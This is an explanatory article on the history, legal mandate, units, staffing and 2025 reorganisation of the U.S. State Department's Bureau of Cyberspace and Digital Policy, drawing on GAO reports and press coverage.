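# The U.S. State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy: Founding, Mandate and Role in AI

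## How the State Department came to create a cyber bureau, 2011 to April 2022

The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) is part of the U.S. Department of State. It opened on 4 April 2022 to bring together under one head the department's dealings with other governments on cybersecurity, telecommunications, the digital economy and human rights online. Several offices had previously shared that work, and officials and lawmakers had argued for about five years over whether a single office should do all of it and how senior that office should be.

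Diplomats call the work cyber diplomacy, a term the State Department uses to cover cybercrime, cybersecurity, the digital economy, internet freedom, internet governance and help for countries building up their networks and defences. This list comes from *Cyber Diplomacy* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

A bureau is the State Department's basic working unit. Some bureaus cover a region of the world, while others, called functional bureaus, cover a theme such as arms control or human rights. An assistant secretary normally runs a bureau and reports to an under secretary, who oversees several related bureaus. Above the under secretaries are the deputy secretaries (there were two in 2021) and then the Secretary of State. Foreign governments treat a bureau's place in this hierarchy as a sign of how much its head matters.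 Its place also tends to affect how it approaches its work. An under secretary for arms control is likely to treat a cyberattack as a problem of deterrence, while an under secretary for economic growth is likely to think first of trade and markets. Much of the dispute over a cyber bureau was about which of these officials its head should report to.

### The coordinator's office and its demotion

The State Department set up its first dedicated cyber office, the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues, in February 2011. It was part of the Office of the Secretary rather than under one of the under secretaries. The coordinator, Christopher Painter, led the department's diplomacy on cyber issues and was its link to other federal agencies working on them. That May the White House published an international strategy for cyberspace, which aimed to build agreement among countries on what counts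 as responsible behaviour there.

Rex Tillerson, President Trump's first Secretary of State, reorganised the department in 2017 and announced that he would abolish the coordinator's post and move its staff into the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs. Painter stepped down, and members of both parties in Congress objected (Miller and Izaguirre, 2023, *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*). The office mostly lost rank. Robert Strayer, a deputy assistant secretary (a grade below the head of a bureau), became State's top cyber diplomat and continued the talks on rules of state behaviour and the training of allies. According to CyberScoop's *State Department proposes new $20.8 million cybersecurity bureau*, Strayer denied that the United States had disengaged. Critics replied that the demotion alone signalled a reluctance to shape the rules of state behaviour.

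The House of Representatives passed the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2017, which would have established a cyber office at State, but the bill never became law. Tillerson changed course in February 2018 and proposed a Bureau for Cyberspace and the Digital Economy under an assistant secretary. The department never created that bureau, and Mike Pompeo soon replaced Tillerson as secretary of state.

By June 2018 officials had drawn up four options, which GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021) describes. Three would have given the whole subject to a single under secretary, either for economic growth, for political affairs, or for arms control and international security. Pompeo approved the fourth, which gave security to the under secretary for arms control and kept digital policy on the economic side.

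Congress was meanwhile moving in the opposite direction. In January 2019, members of the House introduced a second Cyber Diplomacy Act, with 29 co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, but the full House never took it up. In June, State notified Congress that it planned to create a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies (CSET), with 80 full-time staff and a projected budget of $20.8 million. The bureau would have combined the coordinator's office with a smaller office from the arms control side, under an ambassador-at-large, an official who holds an ambassador's rank but isn't posted to a single country.

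| | Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2019 | State's CSET plan of June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| International cybersecurity | New office | New bureau |
| Digital economy | New office | Stays with the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs |
| Internet freedom | New office | Stays with the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor |
| Head answers to | Under Secretary for Political Affairs or someone higher, for the first four years | Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security |

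### Security alone, or security with economics and rights

State told Congress that the narrow design would align cyber work with the department's other international security work, improve coordination with the national security agencies, and build lasting technical expertise. Officials regarded the digital economy and internet freedom, which already had their own bureaus, as separate subjects.

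In *Cyberspace Security Diplomacy*, a talk at the department's training institute, Christopher Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, described the response to a cyberattack on the country of Georgia in October 2019. The attack had disrupted several thousand websites and at least two television stations. Georgia issued a statement, the United States publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, and seventeen other countries joined in. This work looks a good deal like arms control, in that diplomats get states to agree on rules, identify who broke them, and try to impose consequences. *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (Bugos, 2021) also quotes Ford's argument that the department needed full-time specialists in the security problems of new technologies, from artificial intelligence to hypersonic weapons.

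Eliot Engel, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought the plan was too narrow. He said Congress and outside experts had repeatedly warned that State had to elevate its work on economic interests and internet freedom along with security. Painter called the plan "balkanized" and predicted turf battles inside the department and confusion among foreign partners.

Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks are an example of what they had in mind. Ford listed 5G among the security problems that CSET would handle. But a government choosing a 5G supplier is also making a commercial decision, under trade and data privacy rules that the CSET plan left to the economic bureau. An American diplomat trying to influence that choice would have needed two bureaus, reporting to different under secretaries, to agree on what to say.

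State's own staff had predicted this in their June 2018 slides, which listed three drawbacks of the split: no single bureau would cover the whole subject, economic questions with a cyber side would be hard to coordinate, and having two senior officials in charge would complicate any joint position. The slides are better evidence against the narrow plan than Painter's prediction, because Painter had run the office that Tillerson demoted and could be expected to want a strong successor to it. They are still only a forecast, and nobody on either side had measured how many problems the existing division of labour was causing.

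Engel put a hold on the plan. Spending law requires State to notify Congress at least 15 days before it commits money to a new bureau. It does not require Congress's consent, but by custom departments do not proceed over the objection of a committee that oversees them. Eleven months after the notification, Ford was still waiting for Congress to agree.

In 2020, two expert commissions disagreed about where in the department to place the bureau. In March, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and officials that Congress had set up to propose a cyber strategy, recommended that the bureau's head report to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs or someone higher, as the House bill did. In July, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence preferred placing the bureau under the arms control under secretary, as State did.

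### GAO's two findings

GAO reviewed how State had planned the bureau but did not judge which design was better. It reported in September 2020 that State had not involved the six departments that work with it on cyber diplomacy: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury. Officials at all six said they had been unaware of the plan.

GAO recommended that State consult other departments, and State refused. Its officials wrote that the reform was internal, so other departments were not "stakeholders" in it, and that they knew of none that had consulted State before reorganising their own cyber offices. Other departments may well skip such consultation, but that doesn't make it good practice. GAO's argument also had a gap, because GAO warned of overlap and duplication between agencies without examining whether State's existing work suffered from either.

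Pompeo approved CSET on 7 January 2021, thirteen days before the administration ended, citing threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Experts criticised the move as rushed and the office as poorly planned, according to The Hill's *State Department formally launches new cyber bureau*.

GAO's second report, three weeks later, gave the critics some support. When the auditors asked for the data and evidence behind the plan, State gave them the 2018 slides and a memo to the Secretary. The memo differed from the 2019 notification on which offices to merge and on the bureau's mission. Officials did not explain in either document how they would deal with the drawbacks they had listed, and no analysis supported the staffing and funding figures. State answered that the coordinator's office had reported informally to the arms control under secretary since mid-2018 without coordination problems.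 GAO could not confirm this because State supplied no contacts in the other bureaus.

CSET never opened. Under the new Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, the department consulted most of the agencies it had earlier declined to consult. In May and June 2021, it met senior officials from Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *Cyber Diplomacy*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee (Love-Grayer, 2025). GAO's record of the recommendation adds the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which is part of Justice. Neither list includes Energy or the Treasury, but GAO marked the recommendation as implemented.

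GAO also closed its recommendation on data and evidence, after State assessed its gaps in staff and skills, studied earlier reorganisations within the department, and spent months reviewing proposals with people inside and outside it. Love-Grayer told Congress that these reviews had helped to ensure that the final proposal would achieve its intended results. That claim goes further than the reviews support, because the staffing assessments were qualitative and a better planning process does not show that the resulting bureau would work.

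### Blinken's review and the launch

In March 2021 a State Department spokesperson committed Blinken to creating some kind of bureau after a review of its mission, scope and placement, the three points in dispute. Blinken's two deputies, Wendy Sherman and Brian McKeon, led the review. Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, became the new bureau's first acting head. In AFSA's *New Bureau, New Cyber Priorities in Foreign Affairs*, an interview with the diplomats' professional association, she later said the bureau had become possible because of Blinken's wish to rethink the whole department and long consultation with Congress, other agencies, academics and civil society.

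Cyberattacks in 2021 also added to the pressure for a new bureau. Hackers struck numerous American companies, and an attack on Colonial Pipeline caused temporary fuel shortages on the East Coast. Reuters' *U.S. State Department to set up cyber bureau* (2021) presented the bureau as a response to a surge in such ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment.

On 25 October 2021, the department's spokesperson, Ned Price, announced that the bureau would cover international cyberspace security, international digital policy and digital freedom (Price 2021, *Department Press Briefing*). The plan included the digital economy and internet freedom, which CSET would have left to other bureaus, so its scope was much closer to that of the Cyber Diplomacy Acts. That is a larger change than Miller and Izaguirre describe when they write that the bureau's responsibilities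 stayed mostly the same. A reporter had similarly objected that the plan sounded almost exactly like the previous administration's idea with a different reporting line.

The reporting line had also changed. The new bureau's head, again an ambassador-at-large, would report to Deputy Secretary Sherman "for at least the first year". This put the bureau above the rivalry between under secretaries but did not settle where it would sit in the department afterwards. Blinken also assigned critical and emerging technology, which the 2019 plan had combined with cyber issues, to a special envoy outside the bureau.

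Two days later Blinken set out the reasons in a speech on the modernisation of American diplomacy. His five-part agenda was to build expertise in subjects that had become central to national security, give staff more room to offer new ideas, make the workforce more diverse and better supported, improve technology, and conduct more diplomacy in person. The cyber bureau fell under the first part, along with climate, global health, economics and multilateral diplomacy. Blinken (2021), in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken on the Modernization of American Diplomacy*, argued that the United States had "a major stake in shaping the digital revolution". He wanted to prevent attacks on American networks and infrastructure, keep the internet from becoming a tool of repression, shape technical standards, and curb the misuse of surveillance technology. These aims did not fit within the old divisions.

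Nextgov's *Blinken announces new cyber bureau at State* (2021) reported that Senator Angus King, co-chair of the Solarium Commission, praised the plan. On 3 November, McKeon (2021) still described the bureau to a House committee as a proposal to discuss with Congress. It opened in April 2022 with three policy units, and with Bachus in charge until the Senate could confirm an ambassador-at-large. The State Department said in its launch release that the bureau would address the "national security challenges, economic opportunities, and implications for U.S. values" of digital technology, the same three areas that Price had named.

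The State Department created the bureau, which opened in April 2022, on its own authority. Congress wrote it into law that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Accounts of the founding often get this legal basis wrong. An older text of Wikipedia's *Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* says the department established the bureau under the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2021, and The Record's *State Department cyber bureau preps funding blitz aimed at boosting allies' defenses* calls it "Created by Congress in 2022". The House passed the 2021 Act, the third bill of that name, in April of that year, but Congress never enacted it. When the bureau launched, Representative Jim Langevin, a supporter of the bill, was still urging Congress to pass it to ensure the bureau's "long-term viability", according to National Cybersecurity Alliance's *U.S. State Department Unveils New Bureau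 of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*. A Secretary could easily demote an office that rested only on a departmental decision, as Tillerson had done in 2017.

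## The bureau's legal mandate, three policy units and staff, 2022 to 2024

The founding statute, which Congress enacted on 23 December 2022, made a repeat of 2017 harder. It established the bureau and the post of its head in law, so a Secretary could no longer abolish either by reorganising the department. The statute did not mention the three policy units, which left the Secretary largely free to decide how many units the bureau had, what they did and how many people worked in them.

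### The head's rank and duties

Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the head of CDP has the rank of ambassador. The President appoints the head, subject to Senate confirmation. "Ambassador-at-Large" is the department's own title for the job. The head may instead be an assistant secretary, as long as the department stays within its legal limit of 24 assistant secretaries. The head reports to the Deputy Secretary unless the Secretary consults Congress before changing this. Under the statute, the head "should" be competent in both cyber policy and international diplomacy, but this is only advice to the President.

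The first of the head's twenty duties is to serve as the department's "principal cyberspace policy official" and as the Secretary's adviser on cyberspace and digital issues. Grouped by subject, the full list looks like this:

| Subject | Duties |
|---|---|
| Security (5) | Represent State in federal work on deterring and countering adversaries; support international deterrence efforts; coordinate with allies on serious cyber incidents; protect telecommunications from foreign threats; help counter online influence operations |
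| Economics and infrastructure (6) | Promote open and secure networks (listed twice, the second time together with the internet); promote good conditions for technology investment; keep data flowing across borders; secure radio spectrum; encourage common standards |
| Human rights (1) | Promote and protect rights online, including freedom of speech and religion |
| Coordination and training (8) | Serve as principal cyber official; lead State's cyber diplomacy; fit it to the national strategy; work with companies, academics and civil society; lead talks with foreign governments; build foreign capacity; train American diplomats; do whatever else the Secretary assigns |

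The counts are a rough guide to what Congress cared about, because one duty largely repeats another and the single human rights duty is broad. The head must also carry out the country's international cyberspace policy, which is in another chapter of the U.S. Code. That policy favours an internet governed jointly by companies, engineers, civil groups and governments. It also directs the President to seek promises from other countries, such as not to steal trade secrets by hacking, damage critical infrastructure or make companies store data locally.

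Congress made the head of CDP the State Department's principal cyber official, with broad responsibilities but little power over other officials. The statute leaves every other agency's authority unchanged and requires the head to coordinate with Commerce, Homeland Security and any other agency that the National Cyber Director, a White House official, considers appropriate. Responsibilities also overlap inside the department, so the law doesn't settle who leads on every question. CDP's head leads diplomacy on data privacy, but the same section of the U.S. Code makes the assistant secretary for economic affairs responsible for "International data privacy and innovation policies." The assistant secretary for democracy, human rights and labor is responsible for human rights in general.

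To make hiring easier, Congress also allowed the Secretary to appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions in the bureau without the civil service's competitive process. The Secretary may pay them outside the standard federal scale, up to an assistant secretary's salary. The bureau had roughly 100 positions, so this authority covered up to a quarter of the staff.

### The units and where their staff came from

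CDP inherited much of its workforce. According to GAO's January 2024 report, the new bureau took over all positions from the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues, which Painter had once run, and the Division of International Communications and Information Policy, part of the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs. The Record's *State Department launches new cyber bureau* gave the number of existing teams as three, not two. GAO did not match the old positions to the new units, but two of the matches are fairly clear from the subjects they cover.

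The International Cyberspace Security unit took over the coordinator's area of work and probably most of the coordinator's staff. Michele Markoff was its first acting head, according to Security Systems News' *Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy established*, and GAO reported that it had 37 staff. The unit worked on rules for how states should behave in cyberspace. A UN expert group had listed 11 voluntary rules in 2015 and explained them further in 2021. American diplomats then promoted the rules in a larger UN working group, in regional organisations and in talks with individual countries.

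When a state breaks one of these rules, several governments usually blame it together, as they did after the 2019 attack on Georgia. State officials told GAO that a joint accusation is harder to deny and less likely to lead to tit-for-tat retaliation. Bachus gave AFSA the example of a 2022 attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, which affected parts of Europe's energy grid. The United States organised a large coalition to name the attacker. Bachus said she did not know what should happen after an attacker is named. Sanctions were one option, but governments had not agreed on how to punish an attack that falls short of an act of war.

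The International Information and Communications Policy unit also had 37 people. Its first acting head was Stephen Anderson, and its name nearly matches that of the old division in the economic bureau, which probably supplied its staff. The unit promoted competitive and secure telecommunications networks, including 5G, and used licensing, sanctions enforcement and supply chain checks to protect them. Bachus said the bureau's economic work also extended to undersea cables and data centres. This work included technical standards as well. CDP worked with the European Commission on shared principles for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, because countries and companies that write a standard early can shape the equipment everyone later buys.

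The third policy unit, Digital Freedom, had six people. It covered privacy, government interference with the internet, and human rights and civic engagement online. Its first acting coordinator was Blake Peterson, while the other two units each had a deputy assistant secretary. Digital Freedom had no predecessor office as obvious as those of the other units, and the bureau was still advertising jobs there in July 2022.

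Bachus told AFSA that the unit was meant to work closely with the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL), which already had an internet freedom programme. Digital Freedom would take the lead on problems that were mainly about technology policy rather than human rights. In practice, according to GAO, DRL conducted diplomacy on internet freedom and funded civil society projects, while Digital Freedom supplied technical expertise, helped develop positions consistent with DRL's, and worked with partner countries on joint statements. For example, in 2023 the United States was to chair the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, with DRL coordinating and CDP advising.

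Most of the work on internet freedom stayed with DRL, as it would have under CSET, and only six people in CDP's policy units specialised in it. This was a sensible way to avoid duplicating DRL's work, but it weakened the claim that CDP had brought security, economics and rights together. State officials told GAO that they kept roles "deliberately shared" across the department and sorted out overlaps case by case. They said this was helping to avoid conflicts, but GAO still listed clarifying roles as one of the bureau's continuing challenges.

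### The strategy unit and foreign aid

CDP also had a Strategic Planning and Communications Unit, which handled planning, the press and relations with Congress. The unit also managed the bureau's foreign aid through the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership. State led this programme and co-chaired it with the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). The partnership helped developing countries write telecommunications rules, attract investment in networks and improve their cyber defences.

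Much of this aid went through other agencies. GAO listed 11 agreements that CDP managed with them, worth a total of about $101 million. The largest was a $50 million agreement with the Defense Department, running from 2015 to 2025, to help governments protect civilian networks. Ten of the 11 dated from before April 2022, so the bureau was mostly running programmes it had inherited.

A 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry gave State $100 million a year for five years for secure telecommunications and chip supply chains, and part of that money supported the partnership. In December 2023 Congress created a separate fund for cyber and digital aid, and in March 2024 it put $50 million into the fund, according to The Record's *America's cyber ambassador on how to spend $50 million in foreign aid*. These sums were much larger than the cost of running the bureau.

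### Leaders, money and hiring

Bachus ran the bureau for its first five months. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported Nathaniel Fick's nomination on 14 September 2022, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Reports of Committees* (2022), and the full Senate confirmed him the next day. He took office on 21 September as the first ambassador-at-large. Fick was a former Marine who had run Endgame, a cybersecurity software company, from 2012 until another company bought it in 2019, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nathaniel C. Fick* (2024). Bachus, a diplomat since 1998, remained as his principal deputy. Three months later, Congress recommended that the bureau's head have experience in both cybersecurity and diplomacy, which Fick and Bachus had between them.

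The bureau's operating money came from the account that pays for most of State's diplomacy. GAO's two reports give these figures:

| Fiscal year | GAO, January 2024 | GAO, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $18 million, 92 positions | No figure |
| 2023 | $21 million | About $24 million, 108 positions |
| 2024 | No figure | About $24 million, 108 positions |

The second report does not explain why its figure for 2023 is about $3 million higher. The first may have used State's original allocation, and the second the amount after transfers during the year. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2024) records that such transfers left the comptroller's bureau with $490,000 more than its enacted budget at the end of 2023. That was a change of only 0.3 percent, while CDP's figure rose by about 14 percent, so this explanation is a guess. The same document repeats the 2023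 totals of some other bureaus as estimates for 2024, which may be why CDP's figures for the two later years look identical.

In July 2022 Bachus said the bureau needed another 40 to 50 people and that hiring was moving "a little slower than maybe we would like". Each new job needed a formal classification before she could advertise it, so she borrowed staff on temporary assignments. By 2023 officials considered the bureau fully operational, but it still needed more people to grow. Fick told GAO that competing with private companies for the right skills would be a challenge. State had used a direct hiring authority and a fellowship for technology specialists, and it was exploring other special hiring methods. GAO's account of these efforts does not mention the 25 special appointments that Congress had allowed.

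The bureau also trained diplomats who worked elsewhere in the department. It set up a course for cyber and digital policy officers at the Foreign Service Institute, State's training school, and Fick wanted a graduate in every embassy by the end of 2024. In January 2024, he told a House subcommittee that the department was on track to reach "virtually every U.S. mission" (Fick, 2024, *Statement for the Record*). The course had more than 200 graduates by the time he spoke to CyberScoop later that year (*Deterrence in cyberspace is possible — and ‘urgent’ — amid ‘alarming’ hybrid attacks*), and a CDP official put the number at over 250 by March 2025.

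The number of graduates doesn't show whether every embassy had one, since some embassies may have had several. Diplomats also change posts every few years, so the department would have to keep training people to maintain its coverage. The number also doesn't measure how much the graduates learned. CDP surveyed the department's cyber skills in November 2022 and planned to repeat the survey, which would be a better test.

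### Costa Rica

In spring 2022, as the bureau was starting work, ransomware gangs attacked Costa Rica's government, hitting the finance ministry and social security fund and disrupting health care, tax collection and customs. One gang, Conti, demanded $20 million, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023). President Rodrigo Chaves declared a state of emergency, and the United States sent experts to help with the recovery. In January 2023, another attack locked 12 servers at the transport ministry.

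Chaves asked for longer-term help, and a White House official travelled to Costa Rica that March to announce $25 million in support (Watson, 2023, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*). Most of the money was for a security operations centre in the ministry of science and technology, where staff would watch government networks for attacks and coordinate the response. The rest would pay for training, equipment and software licences. Defense One (2023) reported that the State Department would fund and run the programme, and The Tico Times (2023), in *US Donates $25M to Boost Costa Rica's Cybersecurity*, identified CDP as the office working with the ministry.

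The department was also advising Costa Rica on its 5G network and wanted the government to buy from "trusted" suppliers, meaning companies that a hostile government could not easily pressure. In practice, this ruled out Chinese firms such as Huawei. Department officials told GAO they expected their advice to lead to contracts with trusted suppliers. In August 2023, President Biden praised Costa Rica's commitment to use them in its upcoming 5G auction, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Rodrigo Chaves Robles* (2023). The department also held a workshop to show other Latin American governments how to adapt Costa Rica's approach.

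These accounts do not name the unit responsible for each activity. Based on the units' duties, International Information and Communications Policy probably gave the 5G advice, International Cyberspace Security responded to the attacks, and the strategy unit managed any aid that passed through the partnership. Digital Freedom has no recorded role in this work.

Fick called Costa Rica "a really interesting test case". He told CyberScoop that its government had taken a hard line on suppliers, had urged its neighbours to do the same, and was attracting technology companies as a result. Supporters of a broad bureau had hoped for something like this, since one bureau could handle both the security aid and the commercial side of 5G.

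It is still hard to say how much the new structure mattered. Costa Rica had just suffered a national emergency, which gave it strong reasons to take security seriously. In June 2021, ten months before CDP existed, State had already reached a 5G agreement with Albania that discouraged the use of untrusted suppliers. Fick's evidence was about policy and investment, so it does not show whether Costa Rica's networks had become harder to attack.

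In August 2023 the U.S. military announced a $9.8 million project, separate from CDP's work in Costa Rica, to help the country's public security ministry build its own cyber operations centre by 2026, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023). Within five months, two parts of the U.S. government had promised such centres to different Costa Rican ministries. The ministries may well have had different needs, but a lead office for cyber diplomacy has to make sure that such projects fit together.

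### GAO's evaluation

The law that established CDP also required GAO to review the country's cyber diplomacy. In its January 2024 report, GAO found that the bureau had put State in a better position to achieve its goals. The evidence came largely from State officials, who said that an ambassador could meet more senior people in foreign governments and that cyber issues now got more attention inside the department. Fick pointed out that the cyber session at the 2023 conference of American ambassadors had been full. These benefits are plausible, but the people describing them had built the bureau or worked with it.

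GAO also checked the bureau against eight practices it recommends for government reorganisations: leadership, accountability, an implementation team, an implementation plan, employee engagement, diversity, workforce planning and recruitment. It marked all eight as "addressed", an improvement on the planning of CSET.

GAO assessed how State had set up the bureau, not whether its diplomacy succeeded. On leadership, GAO asked whether the department had put someone in charge of the reform, and on planning, whether it had goals and a timetable. On accountability, GAO accepted a system of quarterly reviews and performance targets that would show results later.

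In April 2025, GAO told a House subcommittee that it had not assessed CDP's progress on the international cyber strategy State published in May 2024. GAO said it was too early to tell whether the bureau's work was producing measurable results, and that the answer would also depend on how closely the strategy's goals matched the new administration's.

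## The 2025 reorganisation and the bureau that remained

Nathaniel Fick left CDP in January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, and Jennifer Bachus became acting head again. On 22 April the new Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a department-wide reorganisation. He planned to close 132 offices and cut about 15 percent of domestic staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*. The head of CDP would report to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment instead of the Deputy Secretary. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats, on the arms control side of the department, would take over cybersecurity. This revived the split between security and digital policy that Pompeo had approved in 2018.

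Rubio's reasons for the reorganisation concerned the whole department. In *Building An America First State Department*, Rubio (2025) called it "bloated, bureaucratic, and unable to perform its essential diplomatic mission" and complained of 15 years of growth and soaring costs. According to NAFSA, an association of international educators, he promised to remove redundant offices and end programmes that no statute required and that did not serve core national interests. CDP was part of the growth he complained about, though its founding statute protected it from abolition.

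### Where the units went

The department gave Congress the details in the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), and set a deadline of 1 July for the changes. The notification leaked in a version dated 29 May, which FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* confirmed was authentic. By mid-July, Cybersecurity Dive could report where each part of CDP was going:

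| Part of CDP | Destination in July 2025 | Under secretary in charge |
|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Bureau of Emerging Threats | Arms Control and International Security |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Stayed in CDP | Economic Growth |
| Digital Freedom | Effectively closed; many staff sent to the under secretary's office | Public Diplomacy |
| Strategy unit: foreign aid team | Stayed in CDP | Economic Growth |
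| Strategy unit: planning and communications team | Under secretary's office | Economic Growth |

The security unit moved with all three of its offices to the planned Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose only other office came from an arms control bureau. One of the three negotiated rules for state behaviour, another worked with foreign governments and helped them build up their defences, and the third managed threats. The department said the new bureau would address autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence, the militarisation of space and engineered bioweapons, but did not list cyberattacks. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that cybersecurity "is not 'emerging'" and wondered whether the planners understood it.

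Digital Freedom's staff went to public diplomacy, which runs exchanges and communicates with foreign audiences. This was an odd choice if the aim was to remove duplication, because Digital Freedom overlapped most with DRL, the human rights bureau. State was also cutting DRL back, and told Congress that a new Office of Natural Rights there would lay the groundwork for criticising "free speech backsliding in Europe and other developed nations". After July 2025, CDP had no unit for rights online.

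The department also estimated that the changes would take $19.5 million a year in salaries and related costs from CDP and give it $4.1 million, a net loss of $15.4 million. GAO had put the bureau's operating budget for 2024 at about $24 million, so the planned loss was nearly two-thirds of that. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but they suggest that CDP was losing much more than a change of reporting line would require.

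### The dismissals of July 2025

In return, the plan was supposed to give CDP the functions of three science and technology offices, which State intended to close. A new deputy assistant secretary in CDP would oversee this work. The best known was the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH), which handled diplomacy on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biotechnology. The others were the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation and the office of the Secretary's science adviser.

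A federal district court had blocked the layoffs, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in early July. On 11 July the department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers. The dismissed staff included all five civil servants in S/TECH, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FedScoop's sources estimated that about 17 people, including contractors, lost their jobs when the science cooperation office closed. Some of its employees had spent their last weeks handing over work to colleagues in other units, but the department dismissed some of those colleagues too.

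CDP lost between nine and eleven people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Five came from the eight-person team for bilateral and regional affairs, including its director, and two from the strategy office, including its deputy director. Another was Liesyl Franz, who led the security unit and had more than 20 years' experience in cyber policy. Two people told Nextgov/FCW (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, 2025) that she had received a termination notice, while a former official said she was on administrative leave. Cybersecurity Dive reported that her dismissal was not yet final because senior executives have the right to appeal.

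The nine to eleven people held about a tenth of CDP's 108 positions. But other staff had already accepted offers to resign or retire early, according to CyberScoop's *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives*, a commentary critical of the changes. The department also reassigned Bachus, who told her staff on a Thursday that she would leave at the end of the week.

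### Testing the move against the founding statute

Congress had anticipated that a Secretary might want to move CDP. Under the U.S. Code, the bureau's head may report to an under secretary if the Secretary first consults the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees and sends them a report, both at least 15 days before the change. The law also specifies what the report must contain. State attached one to its notification, and it met some of the requirements better than others:

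| Requirement | What State did |
|---|---|
| Consult the two committees | Cited briefings to Congress on the wider reorganisation that had covered CDP's reporting line |
| Consult other federal agencies involved in cyber policy | Named none; wrote that Rubio, who was also national security adviser, had "considered interagency equities" |
| Consult the parts of State that handle cyber policy | Cited talks with affected bureaus and under secretaries, and comments from staff |
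| Describe and justify the new reporting line | Did so, mainly on commercial grounds |
| Explain how it would help the head with security, economic and human rights work | Explained the economic benefits; offered little on security and nothing on human rights |

The notification is addressed to both committees and was probably early enough, since 29 May was 33 days before the deadline for the changes. It is harder to establish whether the committees were really consulted. *Leaked State Department Memo Reveals Profound Restructuring* (Butler, 2025) reports that most of the lawmakers Butler asked about the notification had not seen it, including Senator Chris Murphy, a member of the Foreign Relations Committee. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, did know of it and said he had "weekly phone calls about restructuring" with Rubio. The public record does not show whether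 they discussed CDP, or whether anyone consulted the Senate committee beyond the briefings that State cited.

The report's failure to show that State consulted other agencies is more serious. Two years after GAO criticised State for not consulting them on the 2019 plan, Congress made such consultation a condition of moving the bureau. Rubio's second job gave him a view across the government, but the law requires asking other agencies for their opinions, which is different from considering their interests. State may have asked them without mentioning it, but the law also requires the report to indicate that the Secretary consulted them.

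The rule on CDP's reporting line gives the congressional committees no veto, although Cybersecurity Dive reported in April that Congress had to approve any restructuring. The committees have only the customary power to object, which Engel had used against the 2019 plan. Mast was unlikely to object, since he had welcomed the reorganisation on the day Rubio announced it, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds State Department Reforms* (2025).

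The transfer of the security unit raises a separate legal question, because the rule covers only whom CDP's head reports to. The statute gives the head security duties that would be hard to carry out without the unit's specialists.

Several clauses favour the Secretary, however. The head is to perform "such duties and exercise such powers as the Secretary of State shall prescribe" and to lead cyber diplomacy "in coordination with other relevant bureaus and offices", which implies that other bureaus do some of the work. The Secretary may also exercise powers that the law gives to other State officials, and may delegate the department's functions unless a law specifies otherwise. A critic could reply that the first of these two powers is qualified by the words "except as provided in this section", and that CDP's duties are in the same section. But the statute does not specify which bureau must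 employ the cyber diplomats.

The transfer therefore looks lawful so long as CDP's head still leads on cybersecurity. It would be much harder to defend if the head of Emerging Threats took over that role. State's report to Congress left unclear whether CDP's head would keep it. In the report, State promised that CDP would lead the department's "commercial cyber activity" more effectively, but that is a much narrower role than the one the statute describes.

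### The dispute over the split

Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that recommended the bureau, said that splitting up its work to focus on economics would weaken its authority on national security and contradict "the clear statutory language authored by Congress". Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that the plan appeared to contradict guidance from Congress to integrate cybersecurity with the digital economy, according to CyberScoop.

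Christopher Painter, the former coordinator, thought the bureau would lose standing. He expected "hard security issues" to get less attention under an economic under secretary. CDP's head kept the rank of ambassador, so the bureau lost standing mostly within the department, where it no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

Painter also objected to separating the security and digital policy units, which he called "a recipe for turf wars". Adam Segal, who directs the cyber policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, agreed that cyber threats and the building of digital networks should be handled together, and pointed out that the bureau had been created partly to solve the problem of fragmentation.

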